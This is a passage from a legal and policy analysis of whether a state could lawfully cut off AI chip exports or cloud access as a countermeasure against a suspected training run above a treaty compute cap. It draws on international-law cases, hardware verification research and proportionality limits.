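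Under Article 14, a breach doesn't continue merely because its effects do. If the treaty bans training a model but not keeping it, the breach ends when the training run does. The supplier state could still use countermeasures to press for reparation, such as deletion of the model. But once the dispute was before a court that could bind both states, it would have to suspend them, because the breach would have ceased. If the treaty also banned keeping the model, the breach would last as long as the state kept it.

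### Companies and their governments

A state is responsible for its own conduct, and a company's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the company is registered there or owned by the government. It does count if the company exercised governmental powers, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The ICJ has read "control" strictly, as effective control over the particular operation. A ministry's order to train a model would meet that test, but a subsidy for the data centre would not.

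The hostage crisis in Tehran shows how a state can become responsible in stages. In its 1980 judgment, the ICJ did not treat the militants as Iran's agents when they stormed the American embassy, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the building. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it.

If a government had a duty to prevent banned runs, it would be responsible for its own failure to do so, as Iran was at first in the Tehran hostages case, and no one would have to show that it controlled the company. The Commission's examples of such duties include the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, and Canada was in breach for as long as the pollution continued. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible for not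 warning Britain about mines, regardless of who had laid them.

But the Commission noted that such duties usually require best efforts, meaning all reasonable or necessary measures, rather than a guaranteed result. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although it had not committed the genocide itself. The Court said that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place and the state knew, or should have known, of a serious risk but did not use the means it had to prevent it.

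If courts read an AI treaty the same way, a supplier state could be right that a banned training run took place but wrong that the government had breached the treaty. This could happen if a company lied to a regulator that had licensed it, inspected it properly and closed the site as soon as it learned the truth. Conversely, a government that never inspected anything would not have breached a duty to prevent banned runs if no company had attempted one, though it might have breached a separate duty to inspect.

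| Duty in the treaty | What the supplier state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Not to carry out banned runs | A run above the cap, carried out by the state or by a company acting on its orders or under its control |
| To prevent banned runs on its territory | A run above the cap, and a government that knew or should have known of the risk and did not take reasonable steps |
| To guarantee that no banned run takes place there | A run above the cap on that territory |
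| To declare chip clusters and large runs | A cluster or run that the state did not declare |

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's "responsibility to ensure" that its mining companies obey the rules as a duty of due diligence. A treaty intended to require states to guarantee the result would have to make that clear.

The call to comply can help the supplier state prove its case under a duty to prevent. Before the call, the suspected government can plausibly say it didn't know about the training. Afterwards it knows that another party suspects a training run at a particular site, and if it doesn't investigate, its inaction becomes evidence against it. This is a practical reason to make the call specific and to leave time for an answer.

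If a company from the suspected state trains a model on servers in a third country, the duty to prevent the run would normally fall on that country. Cutting off chips to the company's home state would then punish a government that may not have breached any obligation, unless the treaty also requires governments to control their companies abroad.

### Who counts as injured

Only an injured state has a settled right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, a state is injured if another state breaches a duty owed to it individually, such as one under a treaty between the two. When a duty is owed to a group of states, a member is injured if the breach specially affects it, as when waste dumped illegally at sea washes up on its beaches. Under Article 42(b)(ii), every other party is also injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them "with respect to the further performance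 of the obligation". The Commission's examples include disarmament treaties and the Antarctic Treaty. If one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed area, every other party could demand that it withdraw the claim, even if none had lost anything measurable.

A training cap would probably fall into this category too, since few governments would forgo powerful models while their rivals built them. But the Commission wanted the category to be narrow and warned that not every breach of such a treaty would qualify. A secret run a thousand times over the cap would change every party's position, but a run 10 per cent over it or a late declaration probably wouldn't. The supplier state would often have to decide without knowing which of these it faced.

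The law of treaties uses a similar test for a different remedy, suspension of the treaty. Any party may suspend the treaty after a material breach that meets the test, and suspension might release the supplier state from a promise of chips in the same treaty. But it would apply to the supplier's relations with all the parties, not just the one in breach, so innocent importers could lose their chips as well.

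A supplier state can require the buyer's government to promise it directly, in the supply agreement, that nobody will use the chips for banned training. Any breach would then injure the supplier state individually. The AI treaty could also provide that a banned run of any size injures every party.

If the supplier state isn't injured but the duty protects a collective interest, Article 48 still lets it demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state make reparation to the injured states. The Commission left open whether a state that isn't injured may also take countermeasures, and Article 54 preserves only its right to take "lawful measures".

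Since Russia invaded Ukraine, scholars have returned to the question of whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, mainly because Western governments wanted to know whether they could confiscate Russian state assets. In 2024 Philippa Webb, in a report for the European Parliament's research service, described state practice in favour of such countermeasures as "virtually uniform". Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston argued that year that they were lawful under customary law, and that states could show their belief in the rule tacitly. Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu, however, concluded that the law remained uncertain.

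Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, argued that no custom yet permits countermeasures by uninjured states. Most of the practice that might support one comes from the United States, the EU and their partners, which usually present their sanctions as foreign policy, rarely give a legal justification, and may well regard the sanctions as retorsion. Hofer also found that the few governments that had taken a position were divided. Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Costa Rica and Italy supported such countermeasures, while France had stated that they "are not authorised".

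Hofer is more persuasive about custom, because a government's conduct is weak evidence of a legal right if the government never claims that right. The United States has avoided this problem over Ukraine by claiming to be an injured state itself. A supplier state would be safer making the same claim under Article 42(b)(ii). If it relied on a right to act on behalf of other states, its cut-off could be unlawful even if it was correct that the training run took place, that the government was responsible and that the run breached the treaty.

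### Finding the chips

The supplier state would also have to prove that the training run took place, and a court would probably want clear and convincing evidence. Before anyone has inspected the site, most of the evidence will be about hardware.

Registries and sales records are good at showing who owns chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to other owners, including smaller companies that are hard to track individually. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house about 15 per cent of all the chips, in a survey that looked only for large data centres. Because these gaps are so large, a batch of chips that is unaccounted for is weak evidence that anyone is hiding it.

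Satellites can find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. One classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 H100s would pass the cap in about a month. In electricity records, a steady 10-megawatt load could equally be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a hospital campus. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as a treaty's limits were lowered, finding hidden computing would be the first part of verification to fail.

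Inspectors could do much better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. They also suggested that the operator log what every chip has done. Inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the log, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned run.

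That standard is demanding. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run that just reached the cap would use about 700,000 of them. If a tenth of the log were missing, the gap would be large enough to hide such a run, and inspectors could neither rule out a banned run nor show that one had happened. They would also struggle to tell an honest operator with poor records from a dishonest one. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the other methods they reviewed to need years of research before they could be used.

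### Telling banned training from permitted work

Researchers have made a good deal of progress in telling what chips are doing from signals such as power use, which Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 would be difficult. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable, so that inspectors would not have to trust the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre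 Power*, measured power at the supply to a whole site.

| Method | Correct results | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | 98.9% of training runs detected | 3.06% of other work | 1,404 runs on nine chip models |
| Power-cable sensor, trained to sort types of work | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | Included in that figure | 930 recordings from one chip |
| Power-cable sensor, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of training detected | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle | 23.4 hours on one chip |
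| Meter for a whole site | At least 96% of training detected | 1% of five-minute readings | Simulated data only |

These are strong results, but detection was less reliable in some tests where the operator disguised the training. False alarms matter more to a state worried about acting in error. Suppose one job in a hundred is training and inspectors apply the first method in the table to 1,000 jobs. They would catch nearly all 10 real cases but also flag about 30 jobs that were not training, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. That share would be smaller at a site that inspectors already had good reason to suspect.

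The problem grows with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip behaved that way, a site with 10,000 of them would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The whole-site meter would raise about three a day at an innocent site if one in every hundred five-minute readings caused a false alarm. Combining readings over time greatly reduces false alarms. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day's readings into one verdict, only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days caused an alarm.

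Some permitted work closely resembles training. The site meter detects the regular rise and fall in power, roughly once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. It can't tell whether the computation is training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers dedicated to reading users' prompts, or running large batches of test questions, may follow a similar rhythm. Inspectors can also cause false alarms by carelessly leaving permitted activity out of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the monitor flagged all of it. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor flagged 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time as suspicious.

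Training is also not a breach in itself, because the hypothetical treaty bans only runs above the cap. A company may lawfully train small models or adapt existing ones. Detecting training would therefore not show a breach without an estimate of the total computing used, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only weak bounds on that total.

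No study has measured how often a government working from outside would wrongly conclude that a banned training run was taking place, and because no treaty is in force, there are no past accusations to count. The published rates depend on someone attaching sensors or collecting the chips' readings, and the supplier state would rarely have that access when it has to decide. The rates are better evidence of how well inspectors could confirm or clear a suspicion afterwards.

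Cloud computing is different when the supplier state's own companies run the servers, because those companies can collect the chips' readings at once and count the hours each customer has used.

### The likeliest mistakes

A supplier state that cut off chip exports on outside evidence would most likely be wrong about the facts. Registries, satellite images and electricity records show computing capacity but not its use, which a state may be tempted to infer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service.

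The United States made this kind of mistake in 2002, when it publicly claimed that high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency thought they were for artillery rockets, and after the invasion American investigators found no revived nuclear programme. But a Security Council resolution barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so an accusation limited to the attempted purchase would have been correct. Similarly, a supplier state would be much less likely to be wrong in accusing another government of failing to declare chips than in accusing it of using them for a banned training run.

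Misreading the treaty is the next most likely error, because a supplier state has good reasons to act early. It may treat a stockpile of chips or an unfinished training run as a breach, or assume that a government is in breach because a company broke the rules. Its lawyers can prevent both mistakes if they have time to check the wording, but governments in a hurry don't always consult them.

Blaming the wrong state is less likely with chips than with cyber operations, because a data centre stays in one place, while cyber operations can pass through servers in many countries. With cloud access, blaming the wrong state may be the main risk. The provider can see what a job is doing but may know little about who is behind the account, so the supplier state could be right about the training run and still cut off the wrong country.

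## Whether cutting off chips or cloud access would be urgent, reversible and proportionate

The supplier state may be right on all of these points: a banned run is under way, the suspected government is responsible for it, and the supplier state is an injured state that had promised the chips or cloud access it now wants to withhold. The cut-off must still meet the other conditions for a countermeasure. Stopping chips and stopping cloud access have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to test them separately.

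### How quickly a run reaches the cap

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format Scher and colleagues use as their standard. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, which is why the earlier examples assumed 40 per cent of full speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

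Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chip does twice as fast. Their definition counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a company that trains this way also reaches the cap sooner.

| Number of H100s | 16-bit arithmetic, 40% use | 8-bit arithmetic, 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
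| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |

On the slower assumptions, a cluster of more than about 5,900 chips would pass the cap within the five days that the draft treaty allows for clarification. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest cluster in March 2025 had 200,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they would pass the cap in about three and a half hours.

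But a run does not necessarily become dangerous as soon as it passes the cap. A run a hundred times over the cap on 100,000 chips would break the treaty after seven hours and continue for another 29 days. Waiting five days would allow the supplier state time to give notice and offer to negotiate, while about a sixth of the run was completed. A run on 10,000 chips that stopped just above the cap would be over in three days. So the case for skipping notice is strongest for the smallest breaches, for which a severe measure is also hardest to justify. This would change if better algorithms made small runs dangerous, as Scher and colleagues expect.

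### What a cut-off can stop in time

An urgent countermeasure must be necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. Stopping chip exports can't preserve that state's right to have a current training run stay under the cap, because an export stop doesn't affect a run on chips that the suspected state already has.

Cutting off chips might be urgent if a shipment was about to join the cluster. Suppose the site has 4,000 H100s and another 6,000 are waiting at a port. The 4,000 would take a little over a week to reach the cap, and all 10,000 would take about three days. But shipping, installing and connecting the 6,000 would probably take longer than a week, so they would arrive too late to matter to this run. They would matter to the next run, but the supplier state would have time to give notice first, because the draft treaty would require governments to announce any transfer of AI chips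 at least 14 days ahead.

Ending cloud access immediately stops a training run hosted there. The supplier state would need no excuse for stopping a confirmed run on its own territory, since the draft treaty obliges it to do so. It might need one if it acted on suspicion, if its companies' servers were in a third country, or if it also suspended the customer's other services.

### Stockpiling and moving the work

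In the Commission's example of urgency, the state in breach has a bank deposit that the injured state can freeze, but that the state in breach can move in minutes. Chips that the supplier state hasn't shipped are different, because the suspected state can order more of them but can't make the supplier state ship them.

Recent American sales to China suggest that stockpiling chips legally is slow. In July 2026, six months after Washington published its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200, commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing caused some of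 the delay, and a government in a hurry would get chips faster. But it would still need weeks, and the supplier state could refuse the licences in the meantime.

Smuggling may be faster, but an export stop wouldn't have much effect on it, with or without notice. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Chips are most like the bank deposit when the buyer has paid for them and they are waiting in a warehouse in the supplier state. Temporarily holding them there would be much like freezing the deposit.

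The case for urgency is much stronger for cloud access. A training run regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, which engineers can use to resume training on other machines. A customer who received a warning could copy a one-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Like the deposit, the checkpoint is within the supplier state's reach but could be gone almost at once. The same is true of the finished model, so a supplier state that wants it deleted as reparation has good reason to act before copies exist abroad, even if training has just ended.

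The customer would also need somewhere to continue training, such as the data centres in third countries that Chinese companies already use. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, based in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies such access. The customer might not need a single large replacement, since Scher and Thiergart warned that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might carry out one large run together.

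A customer's ability to resume a training run elsewhere from a checkpoint both supports and weakens the argument for urgency. The supplier state can say that notice would let the customer move the run out of reach. The suspected state can answer that the run will continue elsewhere anyway, so the cut-off preserves nothing. That answer fails if the supplier state keeps the checkpoint from leaving, because the customer would then have to start again.

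The strongest candidate for an urgent countermeasure is therefore pausing the suspicious job and holding its data, which resembles the "temporary stay orders" the Commission mentioned. Closing the company's email or payroll accounts at the same time would be hard to call urgent, because nothing in them helps the run escape. A government would also find it hard to claim urgency for a measure it phased in over months. The American rule of November 2026 had a 90-day grace period, and AIAIAI.FYI reported that shipments already on their way could arrive until 21 December. The United States did not need to act urgently, because it was not claiming a countermeasure.

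### Stopping the run or pressing the government

Article 49 allows countermeasures only "in order to induce that State to comply". A lawyer for the suspected state could argue that switching off the servers does not induce compliance. Inducement means putting pressure on a government until it changes its mind, whereas here the supplier state has enforced the cap itself and left the government nothing to decide. The WTO panel that rejected Mexico's soft drinks tax also distinguished inducing compliance from enforcing it.

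The supplier state's lawyer would reply that the Commission contrasted inducement with punishment, not with prevention. It described countermeasures as "an instrument for achieving compliance", and stopping the training run achieves compliance. The supplier state has also only withheld its own service, without entering a foreign data centre or damaging anything there. And since Article 52 permits urgent measures to preserve a state's rights, it would be odd if a measure became unlawful because it preserved them too effectively.

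The second argument seems stronger to the extent that the government can still do something to get access restored. The supplier state could offer to restore access once inspectors had seen the job's records and the customer had deleted the checkpoint. If it closed the account permanently and demanded nothing, the cut-off would be much easier to attack as punishment.

A cloud cut-off can also lose its justification by succeeding. Suppose the run has stopped, the customer has deleted the model and the government has paid for any damage. The supplier state may still want a promise that it won't happen again. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures merely to obtain satisfaction, such as an apology, from a government that had already ended its breach and paid for the damage. It took a similar view of countermeasures to obtain a promise not to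 repeat the breach. The supplier state would probably have to restore access even if it still feared another run.

An export stop has the opposite problem. It does not interrupt the training run and works only as pressure, which fits the idea of inducement well but takes months to build. The government's motive is also easier to doubt. A government that has spent years trying to keep a rival's chips a generation behind would struggle to show that its latest restriction was about one training run. The best evidence of the measure's purpose would be how the government ended it. If deliveries resumed the week after inspectors confirmed that the run had stopped, few tribunals would conclude that the real aim was a commercial lead.

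### What a state can restore

Article 49(3) requires a state to choose countermeasures, "as far as possible", that let it resume performing its obligations. In the Danube case the ICJ mentioned reversibility as a condition but didn't need to rule on it, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. The Commission took the idea from the law of treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything that would prevent the treaty from resuming.

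Article 49(3) concerns resuming performance of the obligation and doesn't require the supplier state to undo every loss. If the supplier state can switch the servers back on or release the next shipment, it probably meets the condition, even if the customer has lost a month. The Commission accepted that some effects can't be reversed, but warned that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment. If a state has several lawful and effective countermeasures available, it should choose one that allows performance to resume.

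For cloud computing, this means suspending the job rather than deleting it. After a five-day pause, a customer whose checkpoint survives loses five days and perhaps a few hours of repeated work, but a customer whose checkpoint is gone loses the whole run, and restoring access won't bring it back even if the run was lawful.

Microsoft's dispute with the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy shows how quickly a provider can reverse a cut-off. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49 per cent. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services, including email and collaboration tools, without warning, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services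 to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It switched to email from Rediff, an Indian company, and sued Microsoft.

The Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Microsoft restored services days after suspending them. Nayara, the refiner, said its data was intact. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reported that the lawsuit had ended in Nayara's favour. But according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Nayara withdrew its petition, so we can learn little from the episode about whether the suspension was lawful.

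Microsoft's interruption of service was not a countermeasure, because Microsoft is a company acting on its own reading of the EU's sanctions, and nobody was accusing India of a breach. It is encouraging evidence that a cutoff can be reversed, but it mostly interrupted office work. A provider that suspends a training job may rent the same chips to somebody else the next day, and then it can't restore the customer's place until those chips are free. A supplier state that wanted an easily reversible measure could order the provider to keep the chips idle and pay the provider for them.

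Chip deliveries are harder to restore. The United States halted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. When the more powerful H200 reached China in August 2026, James reported that Chinese-made chips had already taken the market. Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved chips to China in November, and its chief executive didn't say why or whether the halt would be permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

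The American restrictions weren't countermeasures either, but they suggest that a government can restore the legal right to buy chips within months without restoring the trade. Buyers who have seen one cut-off expect another and look for other suppliers. That loss of trust mostly hurts the supplier state's own companies, and it doesn't make the measure irreversible under Article 49(3).

Late deliveries can also be worth less. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, had fallen below ten per cent of the company's AI revenue by January 2026. A supplier state that withheld H100s for two years and then delivered them would have kept its promise only formally. The Commission recognised that delay can make performance worthless, as when a state gives notice of an activity only after it has happened.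 Similarly, a supplier state that failed to provide computing time promised for a particular month could make up for it only with later computing time or money.

### How much is commensurate

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", a stricter test than earlier ones. The 1996 draft said only that countermeasures must not be out of proportion, and the 1978 *Air Service Agreement* tribunal asked whether the American measures were "clearly disproportionate". The Commission chose a positive test in 2001 because it feared that a negative one would leave too much room for abuse. A supplier state therefore may not be treated as leniently as the United States was in 1978.

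The Danube case shows how a state with a good complaint can respond disproportionately. Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water along the border stretch before returning it to the main channel. The ICJ relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which held that states along a navigable river have equal rights in the whole of its course. The ICJ said modern law had extended this principle to other uses of rivers. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource on its own, and the diversion continued to affect the ecology of the land beside the river.

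The Court found that Hungary had agreed in the 1977 treaty to divert the river as a joint project, and that this did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert it alone. The same reasoning could apply to an AI treaty that lets inspectors order chips to be switched off. A government that accepted such a treaty would not have agreed to let another party order this without the inspectors.

In one respect, cutting off chips is easier to defend than diverting a river, because the Danube belonged to both countries before any treaty, while the suspected state has a right to another country's chips only if it was promised them. This difference is smaller if the treaty guaranteed every party access to chips in return for accepting the cap, because the suspected state would then have earned its share.

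The injury that a cut-off must be proportionate to is hard to measure, since a secret run may do no visible harm. The size of the run and the government's role in it are probably the best guides to how grave the breach is. The table shows how much more a wider cut-off costs, using the earlier rental price of 3 dollars an hour. The numbers of accelerators are illustrative.

| What the supplier state cuts off | Accelerators affected | Rent over 30 days | Main difficulty |
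|---|---|---|---|
| The account running the suspicious job | 10,000 | $21.6 million | The customer may move the work |
| All of one company's cloud access | 50,000 | $108 million | Much of the company's work is lawful, and its government may not care |
| A whole country's cloud access | 500,000 | $1.08 billion | Most customers have nothing to do with the run |
| All chip deliveries to a country | None already installed | None at first | The effect grows for years and doesn't stop the run |

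Closing one account is the easiest measure to defend because it withholds only the service used in the breach. It falls short when the supplier state wants to influence a government. A ministry that ordered a secret run may hardly notice the loss of one company's account, but it would notice a country-wide cut-off within hours. A wider measure therefore puts more pressure on the government but is harder to defend as proportionate. The Commission's partial answer was that tribunals may take a clearly disproportionate measure as a sign that the aim was to punish, so a supplier state can't justify unlimited severity by arguing that nothing milder would work.

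A training run 10 per cent over the cap, carried out by a company that had deceived its regulator, would hardly justify more than pausing that company's job, and might not justify any countermeasure. If a government had ordered a run a thousand times over the cap, the supplier state could reasonably extend the measure to state-owned companies and large data centres, but a total ban on chips and cloud access would still be hard to defend as a first step. If the government refused to let inspectors in, the supplier state could widen the measure, explaining each stage. It would also have to justify the stages together, because the Commission noted that a breach doesn't expose a state to every possible combination of countermeasures, regardless of severity.

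AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted 12.58 billion dollars of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Cloud contracts often run for years, so this figure isn't comparable with a month's rent. But it gives an idea of the scale of disruption a court might have to weigh if a government imposed a similar restriction as a countermeasure over a single training run.

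### Hospitals and other bystanders

Countermeasures must respect fundamental human rights, however grave the breach. The Commission quoted a 1997 comment in which the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights distinguished pressure on a governing elite from the "collateral infliction of suffering upon the most vulnerable groups". It also noted that both main UN human rights covenants forbid depriving a people of its means of subsistence.

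A cloud cut-off that took down hospital records or an ambulance dispatch system would run into this limit. Whether the supplier state owes those patients anything is less clear, because they live in another country. The UN committee thinks that states imposing sanctions must take account of people's rights in the target country, but its comments don't bind governments, and the United States has signed the economic and social covenant without ratifying it. The safer course is for the provider to suspend only the accelerators used for training and leave ordinary servers running, which would spare nearly every hospital.

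Users who depend on somebody else's account are harder to spare. A software company may rent accelerators to read X-rays for fifty hospitals, and the provider may see only the company's name. Notice would let such users come forward, so skipping it in an urgent case also removes a protection for bystanders. The supplier state could compensate by pausing only the suspicious job and letting users apply for exemptions on the same day. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states are to minimise harm to civilians and essential services during forcible Protective Actions, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Article 50 has no such exception to its protection of fundamental human rights.

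Cutting off cloud access may harm a whole country that is a bystander to the dispute. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. It had to cut output at its refinery after the sanctions, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributed this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to Microsoft. A longer loss of its business systems might have affected drivers across India, in a dispute about Russia's war.

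A third country that has only lost business can't object to a countermeasure. The Commission noted that suspending a state's transit rights may hurt neighbours who have no rights of their own in the matter, and that companies may lose trade or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement. These effects don't by themselves make the measure unlawful, but Article 51 lets a tribunal consider the position of other affected states. Cutting off a data centre in Singapore because one of its customers is suspect would therefore need a stronger justification than closing that customer's account.

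Foreign investors with treaty rights of their own may be able to object even if their government can't, as in *Corn Products*, but tribunals disagree about this. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, which concerned the same Mexican tax, the majority thought NAFTA's investment rules created obligations between the governments, so a valid countermeasure could have defeated a company's claim. It rejected Mexico's defence partly on proportionality, because Mexico could have pressed the United States without impairing the protection of investors. A supplier state that closed a foreign-owned data centre would face the same objection if pausing one job inside it would have stopped the training run.
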